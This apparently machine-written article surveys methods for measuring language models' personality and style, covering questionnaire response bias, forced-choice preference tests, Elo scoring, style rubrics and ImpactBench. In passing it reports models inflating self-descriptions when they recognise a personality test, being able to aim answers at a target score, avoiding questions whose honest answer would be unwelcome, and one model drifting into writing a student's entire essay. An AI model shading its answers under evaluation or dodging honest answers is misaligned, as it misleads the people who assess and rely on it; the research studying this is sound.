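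*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports that models' answers form coherent and relatively stable profiles, with personality traits steadier than symptoms of psychological disorders. It also acknowledges that the profiles may reflect common patterns in language. A test needs to give stable results, but stability is weak evidence of a trait, because a habit of agreeing can be just as stable. Consistent answers also don't guarantee matching behavior. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), models playing assigned personas gave Big Five answers about as consistent as people's, but the answers barely predicted what the models did.

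### How much of a profile is response bias

Meyer and colleagues set out to measure how much of the difference between models comes from traits and how much from bias. They gave the IPIP-NEO to 56 chat models, 46 open-weight and ten proprietary, asking each item in a new conversation. They compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people.

Their main test, which follows from the formulas above, is the correlation between respondents' average agreement with the forward items and their average agreement with the reversed items. The correlation should be negative if respondents really differ in extraversion, because those who agree most with the forward items should agree least with the reversed ones. It will be positive if respondents differ mostly in how readily they agree, because the same respondents will agree most with both.

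The correlation ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among people, depending on the trait, and from +0.61 to +0.81 among models. The formula (1 + correlation)/2 converts these figures into the share of the variation that comes from bias. For neuroticism, the models' correlation was +0.68, so the share is 1.68/2, or 84%. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation among models and 9–16% among people.

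The researchers also added 24 measures of risk-taking, some of which had no reversed items. On tests with few or no reversed items, the models scored between 0.85 and 0.96 on Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of how closely answers to a test's items agree. A psychologist would normally take this as a sign of a sound test. On balanced tests, the agreement between items fell to about zero. Across the 29 measures, the correlation between the share of reversed items and the average correlation between items was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. A high alpha on a test without reversed items is therefore very weak evidence about a model, and a developer could make a model look more or less neurotic by choosing which items to include.

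*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. Meyer and colleagues later found that some models were biased towards agreement and others towards disagreement. This makes it harder to attribute the bias to training that rewards models for going along with users, which should produce too much agreement.

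Better models have less of this bias, but they still have some. Among the open-weight models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, size made little difference. The proprietary models were less biased. Their bias was as large as a typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large on openness and extraversion. The ten included Claude and GPT-5.4 models available in spring 2026, so newer models may be less biased still, though ten is too few to establish a trend.

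These percentages describe differences between models, so they depend both on how much the models' traits differ and on how much their biases differ. If all 56 models were equally calm and reported it accurately, any remaining differences in their calmness scores would be bias, which would then make up close to 100% of the variation. The result is therefore a strong reason not to rank models by their questionnaire scores, but a weaker reason to conclude that no model has a personality, and Meyer and colleagues leave that question open. They also instructed every model to act as a respondent. A model might take this as a request to imitate a person filling in a survey, in which case the answers wouldn't come from its default persona.

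Some researchers respond to contradictory answers by dropping the items that reveal them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) scored extraversion from forward items only, because the models tended to agree with the reversed ones. This removes the contradiction but leaves the bias in the score. In the playfulness example, it would make Model A look a full point more playful than Model B. It would be better to keep both kinds of item and report the bias, or to report no score.

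### Small differences and familiar questions

The largest of these studies suggests that models differ little in what a Big Five questionnaire measures. Zierahn and colleagues gave the best of their five questionnaires to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variation in scores.

One explanation is that developers train their models towards much the same character. Another is that the models differ in ways that the Big Five items don't pick up. Lu and colleagues found, without relying on ratings, that default personas differ, which gives some support to the second explanation. An earlier paper from Zierahn's group, *LLMs Aren't Human* (2026), checked models' answers to personality tests against six defining characteristics of personality and concluded that the answers fully met none of them.

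Models have also probably read the questionnaires. The Big Five Inventory is all over the internet, with its scoring instructions, and so are many papers about what a healthy or typical profile looks like. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four questionnaires: the Big Five Inventory, one on values, one on moral foundations and one on the Dark Triad. They gave the models several tasks:

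- Recite an item, given the name of the questionnaire and the item's number. Models did badly at this, partly because they paraphrased or refused on copyright grounds.
- Fill in the key word missing from an item. The models got 41% right on average, and GPT-5 got 79%.
- Say which trait an item measures. The average score was 0.95 out of 1.
- Say how many points each answer earns, including on reversed items. GPT-5 was off by only 0.02 points on average.
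- Answer so as to get a particular score. GPT-5 missed the target by 0.11 points on average, and the 21 models together by 0.44.

Not all of this is memorisation, since anyone who knows a little psychology can work out that "talkative" belongs to extraversion. The last task also shows only that models can aim for a score when told to, not that they do so uninstructed. But it undermines a common defence of reversed items, that they are hard to recognise. A model that can tell which items are reversed could give perfectly consistent answers for any personality. The worst-affected questionnaires were the Big Five Inventory and the one on values, which are also among the most used. Newly written items would at least prevent a model from repeating a published answer key, though it could still guess what they measure.

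A model's scores can also depend on the language of the questionnaire. PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, a Hungarian news report, describes a 2026 study in *Royal Society Open Science* by researchers at China's University of Science and Technology. They gave the 60-item Big Five Inventory-2 to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat in English and Chinese, and also in French to Le Chat, which is made by the French company Mistral. Each model completed the questionnaire thirty times in each language, and several models' scores changed with the language.

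Thirty runs make it unlikely that chance alone produced such changes, but they can't show what caused them. A model might really have a different manner in Chinese because it learned from different texts. The Chinese items might also mean something slightly different from the English ones, or the model might agree more readily in one of the languages. A developer can test for this last possibility by calculating the agreement bias separately for each language. A profile that describes a model as "extraverted" should specify the language, and a company with customers in Shanghai shouldn't rely on a profile made in English.

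### Why self-report mixes personality with morals

Response bias is a serious problem, but reversed items are a known remedy. They don't correct for social desirability, the tendency to give whichever answer makes the respondent look good. A model that describes itself favourably will agree with "I sympathise with others' feelings" and disagree with "I insult people". Both answers raise its agreeableness score, just as they would for a truly agreeable model. As Meyer and colleagues point out, social desirability is therefore included in the trait, not the bias, in the formulas above.

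In a study published in *Scientific Reports* in November 2026, Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff of Mainz University questioned seven models and 70 people in German. According to the university's *Chatbots with personality?*, they used rating scales and open questions about interests, hopes and behaviour under stress, and put them to each model ten times. The models' self-descriptions were fairly consistent. They were also more favourable than the people's, with the models presenting themselves as more conscientious, more agreeable and more emotionally stable.

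Ten human raters then read the written answers and judged each writer's personality. They scored the models higher than the people on every trait, with the largest gap on emotional stability. Rating scales alone therefore don't explain the flattering picture. Most of the models were old, such as ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama-3, but there is no obvious reason to expect newer ones to come across less favorably.

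PsyPost reports a study in *PNAS Nexus* in which GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and PaLM-2 shifted their answers towards desirable traits, apparently when they could identify the questions as a personality test. The shift was larger in newer and bigger models. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-trained versions and found that the training moved Big Five scores in the desirable direction, which is roughly what one would expect from post-training. A model that agrees with "I am considerate" may be repeating what its developer wanted it to be.

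This habit also makes separate traits look like one trait. Suppose a model's score on each scale is the sum of its real level of that trait and a bonus for describing itself favourably. The bonus is the same on every scale but differs from model to model. If the real traits have nothing to do with each other, and the bonus varies v times as much as each trait does (in terms of variance), then the correlation between any two scales is

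v / (1 + v)

If the same bonus is added to the scores for two unrelated traits, and its variance equals that of each trait, the scores have a correlation of 0.5. Zierahn and colleagues found that four of the Big Five traits had collapsed into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. To produce a correlation of 0.92 between scores for unrelated traits, the bonus would need 11.5 times the variance of each trait.

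Real traits are rarely completely unrelated, so the true figure would probably be lower. A habit of agreeing could also make scales correlate if most of their items were forward-keyed. But when developers have trained models to different degrees to sound good, the most likely result is a single dimension running from undesirable to desirable. This dimension resembles Saucier's "evil" and "vicious" factor, except that ordinary personality items may be enough to produce it here.

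Much of what makes a self-description desirable is moral. In the IPIP-NEO, agreeableness includes altruism and cooperation, and conscientiousness includes dutifulness. A model that rates itself highly on these is partly claiming to be good. Some of the usual evidence for a questionnaire's validity depends on this overlap. Serapio-García and colleagues took it as evidence for their conscientiousness scores that models with higher scores also valued achievement, conformity and security more, as people do. For Flan-PaLM 540B, the correlations were 0.74, 0.73 and 0.59 respectively. This is a reasonable test of whether a model imitates human personality, but the same correlations should worry a developer who wants to measure manner separately from values.

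Personality questionnaires can also include political statements. A widely used list of 100 Big Five statements contains two about voting, which *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) removed before using the rest.

Self-report doesn't reveal a model's moral positions either. The two models that disagree about lying to the dying father would probably both agree with "I am honest" and "I care about other people's feelings", so a questionnaire would give them the same high scores even though only one of them would lie to him. Those scores would measure how favorably each model describes itself.

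The best protection against flattering self-descriptions is to write items that sound neither good nor bad, such as "I use long sentences" rather than "I am thoughtful." Developers can ask a panel to rate how good or bad each item would sound if a model said it about itself, and keep only those rated near the middle. This works well for formatting and wording, but less well for warmth or patience, which most people like. There is also much less reason to ask a model about something like sentence length, which is easier to measure directly in its writing.

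For traits that can't be made neutral, *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* instead pairs statements about two different traits, matched to sound about equally good, and the model indicates which describes it better. A model can't make itself look better by choosing "I am patient" over "I am imaginative" if both are equally flattering, so the choice has to depend on something other than how good the statements sound.

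## Finding a model's tastes by making it choose

When a model chooses between "I am patient" and "I am imaginative", it is still describing itself. A developer can get closer to its tastes by offering it two story ideas, or two ways of answering a user, and recording which one it chooses. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for a preference inferred from choices rather than statements.

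Making a model choose between two options can reveal a preference that doesn't show up in ratings, because the model can't pick both. A model that rates both plain and ornate poems 5 out of 5 may still pick the plain one nine times in ten when it has to recommend one for a funeral. A model's tendency to agree with statements doesn't affect the result, since there is no statement to agree with.

Choices are also harder to inflate if the options are equally attractive. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* tested nine models playing assigned characters, with instructions either to answer honestly or to make the best impression they could. On rating scales, the second instruction made all nine models look significantly better on each of the Big Five traits, a total of 45 shifts. When the models compared statements of equal desirability, only four of the 45 shifts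 were significant. The comparisons were somewhat worse at recovering the assigned characters, though they also collected half as many answers.

The drawback is that a choice shows only which option a model prefers, not how much it favors either one. Two models may both pick jokes over metaphors even if one jokes constantly and the other hardly ever does. Counting choices doesn't help, because each choice gives a point to one trait instead of another, so every model ends up with the same total. Without a statistical model that puts all the language models on a common scale, a developer can compare how two models rank their tastes but can't say which one has a given taste more strongly.

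### Matching the options

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model prefers realistic stories or whimsical ones, and asks it to write one of these:

- A retired postman finds an undelivered letter and sets out to deliver it.
- A retired postman finds a talking letter and argues with it about stamps.

The two story ideas have the same hero and word count, and nobody does anything wrong in either. If the postman in the first one steamed the letter open, a model might avoid that story because of a moral view about reading other people's mail.

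A panel like the one that sorted the traits can check for moral content, and the developer can drop any pair in which only one option raises a moral objection. Other raters, who don't know what the test is for, can then score each option for quality. In the study of desirability, the two statements in a pair differed by at most 0.18 points on a nine-point scale. Popularity also needs checking, because a model may pick the more popular option to please the user, and because training experiments suggest that unpopular tastes aren't always morally neutral inside a model.

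Some accidental differences will remain (stamps may be funnier than letters, for example), so using twenty pairs with different heroes and plots is much better than repeating one pair twenty times.

Poorly matched options can easily hide a model's tastes. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose which of two questions to answer and then answer it. The models preferred well-written questions. All 20 tended to avoid requests for ethical judgements, and they also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. A developer who paired a well-written question about poetry with a badly written one about the ethics of adultery would therefore learn very little about the model's interest in poetry.

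### Choosing the ingredients of a story

Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Style over Story*, tested literary taste by having models plan a story. They wrote 200 constraints, which are short requirements that a story might meet, and divided them equally among four elements. Each element has five categories of ten constraints:

- Event: changes in what a character knows, changes of direction, disruptions, shifts in relationships, and endings or fadings
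- Style: tone and mood, sentence structure, the handling of time, narrative perspective, and imitation of a named author
- Character: motive, social status, ways of relating to others, cultural identity, and differences such as disability or age
- Setting: period, large-scale place, small-scale place, political order, and cultural context

The six models were GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max. The researchers told them to act as an ordinary writer, a technically excellent one or an innovative one. They also tried five versions of the task, which varied in whether the model saw all 200 constraints at once, whether the elements had labels, and whether the number of choices was fixed. There were 8,820 runs in total. In the main version, the model saw all 200 constraints without labels, in a new random order each time, and had to select exactly 20 and explain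 its choices.

Models selected style constraints 1.78 times as often as event constraints, setting constraints 1.28 times as often, and character constraints 0.98 times as often. In a typical list of 20, that works out at about seven constraints for style, five for setting, and four each for character and event. The preference for style hardly changed with the instructions. When told to be innovative, models chose fewer event and character constraints and more setting constraints, often for surreal or extraterrestrial settings.

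The models also differed in their choices. GPT-4.1 chose style constraints 64% more often than Gemini did. GPT-5 never chose to imitate a named author, while Qwen did so more than seven times as often as Gemini.

Models might choose style constraints because those are the easiest for them to carry out. To check, Jung and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 in some runs which constraints would most improve the story, and in others which would be easiest to carry out. It chose style 11% less often when asked about ease, which is decent evidence that ease doesn't explain the preference, at least for that model.

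It is less clear whether the preference is a taste. The main prompt had models choose the constraints that would be "most useful" for writing a single narrative, so they were judging craft. Many style constraints, such as balancing inner reflection with outer events, suit almost any story, while an event on a space station where gravity responds to emotions suits very few. Models may have picked style partly because it combines well with everything else, although they also preferred settings to events, even though settings exclude one another too.

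The matching was also imperfect. Jung and colleagues aimed for 15 to 20 words per constraint, but "Write like Virginia Woolf" has four. Models tended to avoid constraints that named authors, but they chose a description of Woolf's manner, without her name, about twice as often as chance would predict. They may have been avoiding short constraints, or avoiding imitation of a named person, which some people consider wrong. Some event constraints also have obvious moral weight. In one, a character sets out to end their own life, and a model could avoid it because of safety training rather than a taste for cheerful plots.

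### Choosing a manner of answering

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, devised a test in which a model chooses a manner and then has to use it. They wanted to measure how training changes a model's character without relying on self-report. One trial goes like this:

1. The researchers draw two words at random from a list of 144, such as "poetic" and "methodical".
2. An instruction that the user doesn't see tells the model to answer in one of the two manners, keep to it, and not say which it chose.
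3. The model replies to a real user's message from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.
4. A judge model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the reply and decides which of the two traits it shows.

The researchers used 25,000 of these judgements to score the traits. They tried three wordings of the instruction, telling the model to choose the trait it would most like to adopt, the one that felt most like itself, or one at random. The random wording is a useful control because if "methodical" still wins under it, the result probably reflects a habit of writing methodically more than a choice.

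The method has a weakness at the fourth step. The judge has to name one of the two traits even if the reply shows neither, and a reply full of code may look methodical whichever word the model chose. Judges also make errors.

Maiya and colleagues tested small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. Qwen leaned towards methodical and formal traits, Llama towards colloquial ones, and Gemma towards excitable, enthusiastic and anxious ones. The average correlation between the models' trait rankings was 0.44, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. After the researchers trained all three models to be loving, the average correlation rose to 0.87.

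### From choices to scores

Elo scores, which come from chess, turn many such contests into one ranking. Every trait starts with the same score, often 1,000. If trait A stands D points above trait B, the expected probability that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Turning the formula round gives the gap that corresponds to a winning rate p:

D = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

If a model picks "playful" over "formal" 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1. The gap in points is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds, so "playful" scores about 191 points higher. With a gap of 600 points, the model would pick the higher-scoring option about 97% of the time.

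In chess, a player's score changes after every game by K × (result − expected result), where a win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and K is a fixed number such as 32. If two traits have equal scores, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. An upset moves the scores further, so if "formal" beats "playful" despite trailing by 191 points, it gains 24.

Final Elo scores depend slightly on the order of the trials, which makes sense for chess players who improve but not for a fixed set of answers. The Bradley-Terry model avoids this problem by fitting all the results at once. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) explains that the model gives each item a positive strength, and that the probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. A trait with three times the strength of another therefore wins 75% of the time. Elo uses the same curve to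 relate differences in score to win probabilities. Wang and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model and converted the results to Elo points.

### Position effects and circular choices

Wang and colleagues measured each model's bias towards the first or second option in Elo points. When choosing between work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first position by 964 points, which means the odds of it picking the first of two equally attractive tasks are 257 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second position by 639 points. On the same tasks, the bias averaged 101 points for models that reason before answering and 417 for those that don't.

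Showing each pair in both orders stops this bias from favouring one trait, but the bias still distorts the scores. Suppose a model prefers plain poems to ornate ones by 191 points, and appearing first gives either poem another 191 points. The model will pick the plain poem 90% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average is 70%, which converts to a gap of only 147 points. A model with a strong position bias will seem to have weaker tastes than it has, unless the scoring includes a separate term for position, as Wang and colleagues' scoring did.

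A ranking also assumes that choices are transitive, so that if a model prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Suppose a model picks plain poems over ornate ones because they are clearer, ornate over comic because they are more solemn, and comic over plain because they are livelier. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says such cycles arise when different attributes decide different comparisons. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that the Bradley-Terry model can't represent them. Bradley-Terry would give all three kinds of poem the same score, so a model with three firm preferences would look indifferent.

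A developer can check for this by counting how many sets of three options form a cycle. If the model chose at random, a quarter would. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had fewer cycles when choosing questions (a correlation of −0.67). The same trend for work tasks was much weaker once they excluded models with a strong position bias, which can itself create cycles.

When cycles are common, it may be better to report more than one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues for this, using forced choices between every pair of items in several datasets. One dataset contained jokes, and another contained people the model could sacrifice in a moral dilemma. The scoring is the same for both, so researchers can keep morals out of a ranking of tastes only by choosing which options to include.

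### Nine models and 144 traits

In *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) applied Maiya and colleagues' method to nine models they counted as frontier models in early 2026: GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3 VL, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4 Fast, Kimi K2 Thinking, Ministral 14B and Trinity-Mini. They kept the same 144 words and again used GLM 4.5 Air as the judge, this time because they wanted a base model. Each model went through 10,256 trials, about one for each of the 10,296 possible pairs of words, so each word appeared in about 142 trials.

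The models ranked the traits fairly similarly. The correlation averaged 0.763 across the 36 pairs of models, ranging from 0.636 for Qwen and Trinity to 0.906 for Claude and GPT-5.1. All the models favoured traits such as "systematic", "methodical" and "analytical", and all put "foolish" and "sycophantic" among their bottom 15. Still, with 144 traits, a correlation of 0.763 means that two models' ranks for the same trait typically differ by about 29 places.

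Krishna and colleagues also calculated how much each trait's rank varied between models, using the standard deviation:

| Average rank of trait | Average spread in places | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 9.2 | structured, systematic, precise |
| 21–50 | 18.5 | technical, elaborate, confident |
| 51–100 | 22.5 | reflective, decisive, verbose |
| 101–144 | 15.7 | excitable, passionate, competitive |

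The traits with the largest spread across models included poetic (36.8), contemplative (34.9), simplistic (34.4) and playful (31.1). Random rankings would give a spread of about 42, so the models barely agreed on how poetic to be.

Krishna and colleagues conclude that models get their distinct personalities from the traits in the middle of the ranking. That may be right, but some of the pattern comes from the arithmetic of ranking. A trait can average second place only if nearly every model ranks it near the top, so its rank can't vary much across models. Scores also tend to bunch in the middle, where a small difference in score can move a trait many places. With 142 trials per trait, chance alone would typically shift a score near the middle by about 30 points.

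The study also compared 15 "Assistant" traits, such as precise and factual, with 17 "Creative" ones, such as poetic and humorous. Every model preferred the Assistant traits. GPT-5.1's Creative traits averaged 757 points, so one of them would beat an average trait, which scores 1,000, about 20% of the time. Creative traits averaged closer to 1,000 for Grok, Qwen and Ministral, and Krishna and colleagues call these models more creative. But these models' scores for traits in general were also closer to 1,000, which would happen if the models, or the judge reading their replies, chose more randomly.

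The change from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 is easier to interpret. "Poetic" fell from 29th place to 124th, "enthusiastic" fell 47 places, and "patient" rose from 79th to 17th. This fits users' complaints that the GPT-5 models were colder than GPT-4o.

### Sorting the trait list

Maiya and colleagues wrote their list to cover a range of interaction styles, and it includes some moral words. The questions for sorting traits give roughly these groups, though a panel would probably move some words:

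| Group | Approximate number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stylistic | 110 | structured, poetic, playful, formal, verbose |
| Mixed | 20 | warm, agreeable, empathetic, deferential, cautious |
| Moral or political | 10 | ethical, humble, arrogant, sycophantic, progressive |
| General praise or blame | 2 | wise, foolish |

Most of the convergence remains after the traits are sorted this way. The traits at the top of the rankings, such as structured and systematic, are stylistic, and so are nearly all the Assistant and Creative traits. Agreement at the bottom comes more from moral words and words of general disapproval. It isn't surprising that nine companies all trained their models not to be sycophantic or foolish, and we learn little about the models' style from it.

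If ten such words took the same last ten places in two models' rankings, removing them would, by a rough calculation, lower the published correlation of 0.763 to about 0.71. The models would still have similar styles, but somewhat less so.

It would be better to remove words like "sycophantic" before running the test. "Playful" gains points whenever it beats "sycophantic", and that win may show only that the model avoids flattery. Ambiguous words are also a problem. "Conservative" rose 61 places between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which Krishna and colleagues interpret as part of a more professional character. They may well be right, but the word can also describe a political position, especially in a list that includes "progressive".

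### Whether the choice creates the taste

A model that has to choose between two stories will produce an answer, but the answer may not reflect any preference it already had. Similarly, people who don't care what they drink will still name something if a waiter insists.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested this on 24 models in *Mind the Gap* by adding the options "Equal Preference" and "Depends" to forced-choice questions. When the models compared values such as truthfulness and privacy in the abstract, they chose one of these neutral options between 48% and 100% of the time, depending on the model, so many of the preferences they gave when forced to choose were weak or absent. For most models, the choices they still made between values predicted their forced choices in concrete dilemmas better than the original forced answers did.

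*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found a much smaller effect on questions about social bias, where adding "Prefer not to answer" rarely shifted the models' preferences by more than five percentage points. The two results are compatible because declining to answer is different from having no preference, and a model can choose a neutral option often without changing the balance of its other answers. Neither study was about taste, so a developer should run the test on their own items.

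For example, a model might pick the realistic postman story 75% of the time when it has to choose. If it can also answer "either", it might do so 60% of the time, picking the realistic story 30% of the time and the whimsical one 10%. It still favours realism three to one when it chooses, so the taste seems real but weak. If it instead answered "either" 96% of the time and split the rest evenly, the forced choice probably created the preference.

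A model may also answer "either" out of habit. Some small Mistral models gave a neutral answer in nearly all of Mahajan and colleagues' dilemmas, which may reflect caution about committing themselves more than indifference. To help check, the developer can reword the question several times, asking which story the model would rather write, which it would keep if it had to delete one, and which it would recommend to a friend. A taste should hold across these wordings rather than depend on one phrase.

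Including a case with a known answer also helps. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), the prompt describes a user who is indifferent between vivid and muted finishes. Depending on the version of the task, the model reports the user's stated preference, chooses for the user, or chooses with an "indifferent" option available. If a model keeps picking muted finishes for this user, the preference comes from the model or the test format, since the user has none.

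Even a real taste may appear in only one kind of situation. When Wang and colleagues let 20 models write about anything they liked, a judge model labelled 84% of the 400 essays contemplative. Yet "contemplative" was one of the traits that varied most in Krishna and colleagues' study, where models answered users' requests. A model could be contemplative when it chooses its own topic and brisk when a user asks for a spreadsheet formula, so a profile of its tastes should include what it was doing when it chose.

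## Scoring the style of what a model writes

A developer also needs to look at a model's replies to ordinary requests. Here the model doesn't describe itself or choose between options, so someone else has to decide whether a reply is, for example, playful. The scorer's own tastes and morals can affect the result.

A study of this kind usually takes five steps:

1. Choose requests that resemble what users send.
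2. Collect answers to the same requests from every model, with the same instructions.
3. Use a program to count simple features, such as length.
4. Have a judge model score or compare the answers on traits that a program can't count.
5. Have people score a sample of the answers, and compare their scores with the judge's.

### Choosing requests and counting features

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used 500 English requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Offensive requests and personal information were filtered out. To profile style, a developer should also remove or separately analyse requests for a moral verdict, such as whether to lie to a dying father.

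The results depend on the mix of requests. A model that gets only programming questions will probably look dry, so a company that wants a tutor should test with questions from students.

A program can count a good deal without any help from a judge:

- words per answer and words per sentence
- the share of answers with a bulleted or numbered list
- bold phrases, emoji and exclamation marks per 100 words
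- contractions per 100 words, as one sign of informality
- the share of answers that end with a question

Totals and rates can rank models differently. If one model explains a dishwasher fault in 240 words with 12 bold phrases, and another does it in 40 words with four, the first uses more bold phrases in total but the second uses twice as many per 100 words. The profile can report either figure, as long as it is clearly labeled. The program should skip computer code and text quoted from the user, since neither reflects the model's own style.

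Counting features of a text requires no moral judgment, and anyone can reproduce the counts. But counts miss a lot, because no punctuation mark identifies a joke and "Great." can be sincere or sarcastic.

A list of features drawn up in advance can also leave out the most noticeable one. Findeis and colleagues mention that some OpenAI models brought up goblins far too often because of a flaw in their personality training. Few developers would have thought to check for this. The researchers' toolkit can therefore have a language model compare answers and suggest traits that distinguish them. A panel should sort these suggestions into stylistic, mixed and moral traits like any others, because some of them will be moral.

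### A rubric that describes

A rubric is a set of written instructions that tells a judge what to look for and how to score it. The same trait can appear in a rubric as a description or as an evaluation:

| Describes | Evaluates |
|---|---|
| Uses humour | Is pleasantly humorous |
| Opens with words of sympathy | Is genuinely caring |
| Ends by asking the user a question | Takes a real interest in the user |
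| Adds caveats to its advice | Is responsibly careful |

If a model tells the owner of a broken dishwasher that the pump has gone down the drain, two judges can easily agree that this is a pun but disagree about whether it is pleasant. A judge who dislikes puns would give the reply the same low score for pleasant humour as a reply with no jokes. The developer then can't tell from that score whether the model rarely jokes or jokes badly.

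Evaluative wording also lets moral judgements into style scores. If a model makes a joke while helping someone plan a funeral, a judge may call the joke unpleasant because it is disrespectful. That may be a fair criticism, but it concerns tact, which should be scored separately from whether the model used humour.

Here is what a descriptive scale for humour might look like:

| Score | What the answer contains |
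|---|---|
| 0 | No jokes, wordplay or comic exaggeration |
| 1 | One brief joke in an otherwise serious answer |
| 2 | More than one joke, though most of the answer is serious |
| 3 | Humour in most paragraphs |

The judge should also count jokes that fall flat as humor, and ignore whether a joke suits the occasion, whether the advice is correct and whether it agrees with any opinion in the answer. It should quote the words it based the score on, so that a person can check the score quickly. For some traits it needs a "not applicable" option. A reply containing only a spreadsheet formula, for example, is neither optimistic nor pessimistic.

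### ImpactBench and the scoring of harm and benefit

Some benchmarks are designed to judge behaviour as beneficial or harmful. ImpactBench, a 2026 project led by the MIT Media Lab and several partners, tests whether models support or undermine people's wellbeing. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues' *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes 809 metrics drawn from 26 benchmarks. Each metric pairs a behaviour with a label, with 460 behaviours labelled beneficial and 349 harmful, according to MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*.

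For each metric, a language model writes three situations and adapts each one for a teenager and an adult. Another model then plays the user and holds a conversation with the model under test. Testing ten models on six versions of each of the 809 metrics produces 48,540 conversations. A judge model reads each conversation and decides whether the metric's behaviour is present. The tested model passes if a beneficial behaviour is present or a harmful one is absent. The ten models passed 68.7% of the tests for beneficial behaviour and 53.1% of those for harmful behaviour.

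One of the behaviours labelled harmful is using pet names and terms of endearment. In emotional conversations, the models avoided these only 13.3% of the time. The label makes sense for a project about the risk of lonely people becoming dependent on chatbots. In other settings, a term of endearment is a matter of style. In parts of England, for example, a shopkeeper may call every customer "love". A style profile should record how often a model uses these terms and let whoever runs a school or a dating app decide whether that is acceptable.

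ImpactBench's judge does make a descriptive judgment, though, about whether the pet name is present. The label then turns that judgment into a pass or a fail, so a developer could use the metric without the label. This works less well for a metric such as emotional support free of "dependency-building markers", because the judge has to decide what builds dependency before it can look for the markers.

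The developer would also need new conversations. The technical documentation, MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans*, explains that the simulated user is instructed to probe for failures. Experts judged that 70.9% of the conversations they sampled put significant or extreme pressure on the model. The 13.3% figure therefore does not show how often models use pet names with ordinary users, and MIT Media Lab warns against reading any of the scores that way.

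Long conversations have an advantage, however, because some behaviour appears only gradually. One model began by asking a student for their own ideas and ended by supplying a thesis, an outline and a complete essay. A model's manner might also change, for example from formal in its first reply to joking by the tenth, and a profile built from single replies would miss this.

### Comparing answers in pairs

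Findeis and colleagues compared pairs of answers instead of scoring each one. They argue that judging which of two answers is friendlier is easier than scoring friendliness consistently across thousands of answers.

They paired each model's answer with GPT-4o's answer to the same request. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then went through 40 traits and decided for each one whether the first answer showed more of it, the second did, both did or neither did. To summarise the results, the researchers multiplied two numbers. Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge picked one answer over the other. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Since a coin toss would favour each model half the time, kappa here is

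(p − 0.5) / 0.5

where p is the share of the judge's picks that went to the model under study. The researchers call the product of relevance and kappa the strength of the trait. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive number means that the model shows the trait more than GPT-4o does.

For example, suppose the judge compares 500 pairs for humour. It picks the new model 80 times and GPT-4o 20 times, and sees no difference in the other 400 pairs. Relevance is 100/500, or 0.2. The new model got 80% of the picks, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.6. Strength is relevance times kappa, or 0.12. The formula simplifies to wins minus losses, divided by the number of pairs, which here is (80 − 20)/500.

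This shortcut shows two limits of the measure. A model that beats GPT-4o on humour by 280 to 220, with no ties, also has a strength of 0.12, even though it differs from GPT-4o on every request rather than on one in five. Publishing relevance alongside strength would distinguish the two cases. Strength also reflects how consistently a model shows more of a trait, not how much more. A model whose answers are always ten words longer than GPT-4o's would score 1 for verbosity, as would one whose answers are always ten times as long.

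In April 2025, Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick, but the version on Chatbot Arena was a different, experimental one. Findeis and colleagues compared the two. The Arena version scored 0.97 for being more verbose, 0.96 for using more bold and italics, and 0.95 for being more enthusiastic. A user who chose the public model because of its reputation on the Arena would have got a model with a very different style.

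They also followed three companies' models over about a year. These are some of the strengths relative to GPT-4o:

| Model | Uses bold and italics | Compliments the user's question | Includes ethical considerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.69 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | −0.43 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.42 | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.32 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
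| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
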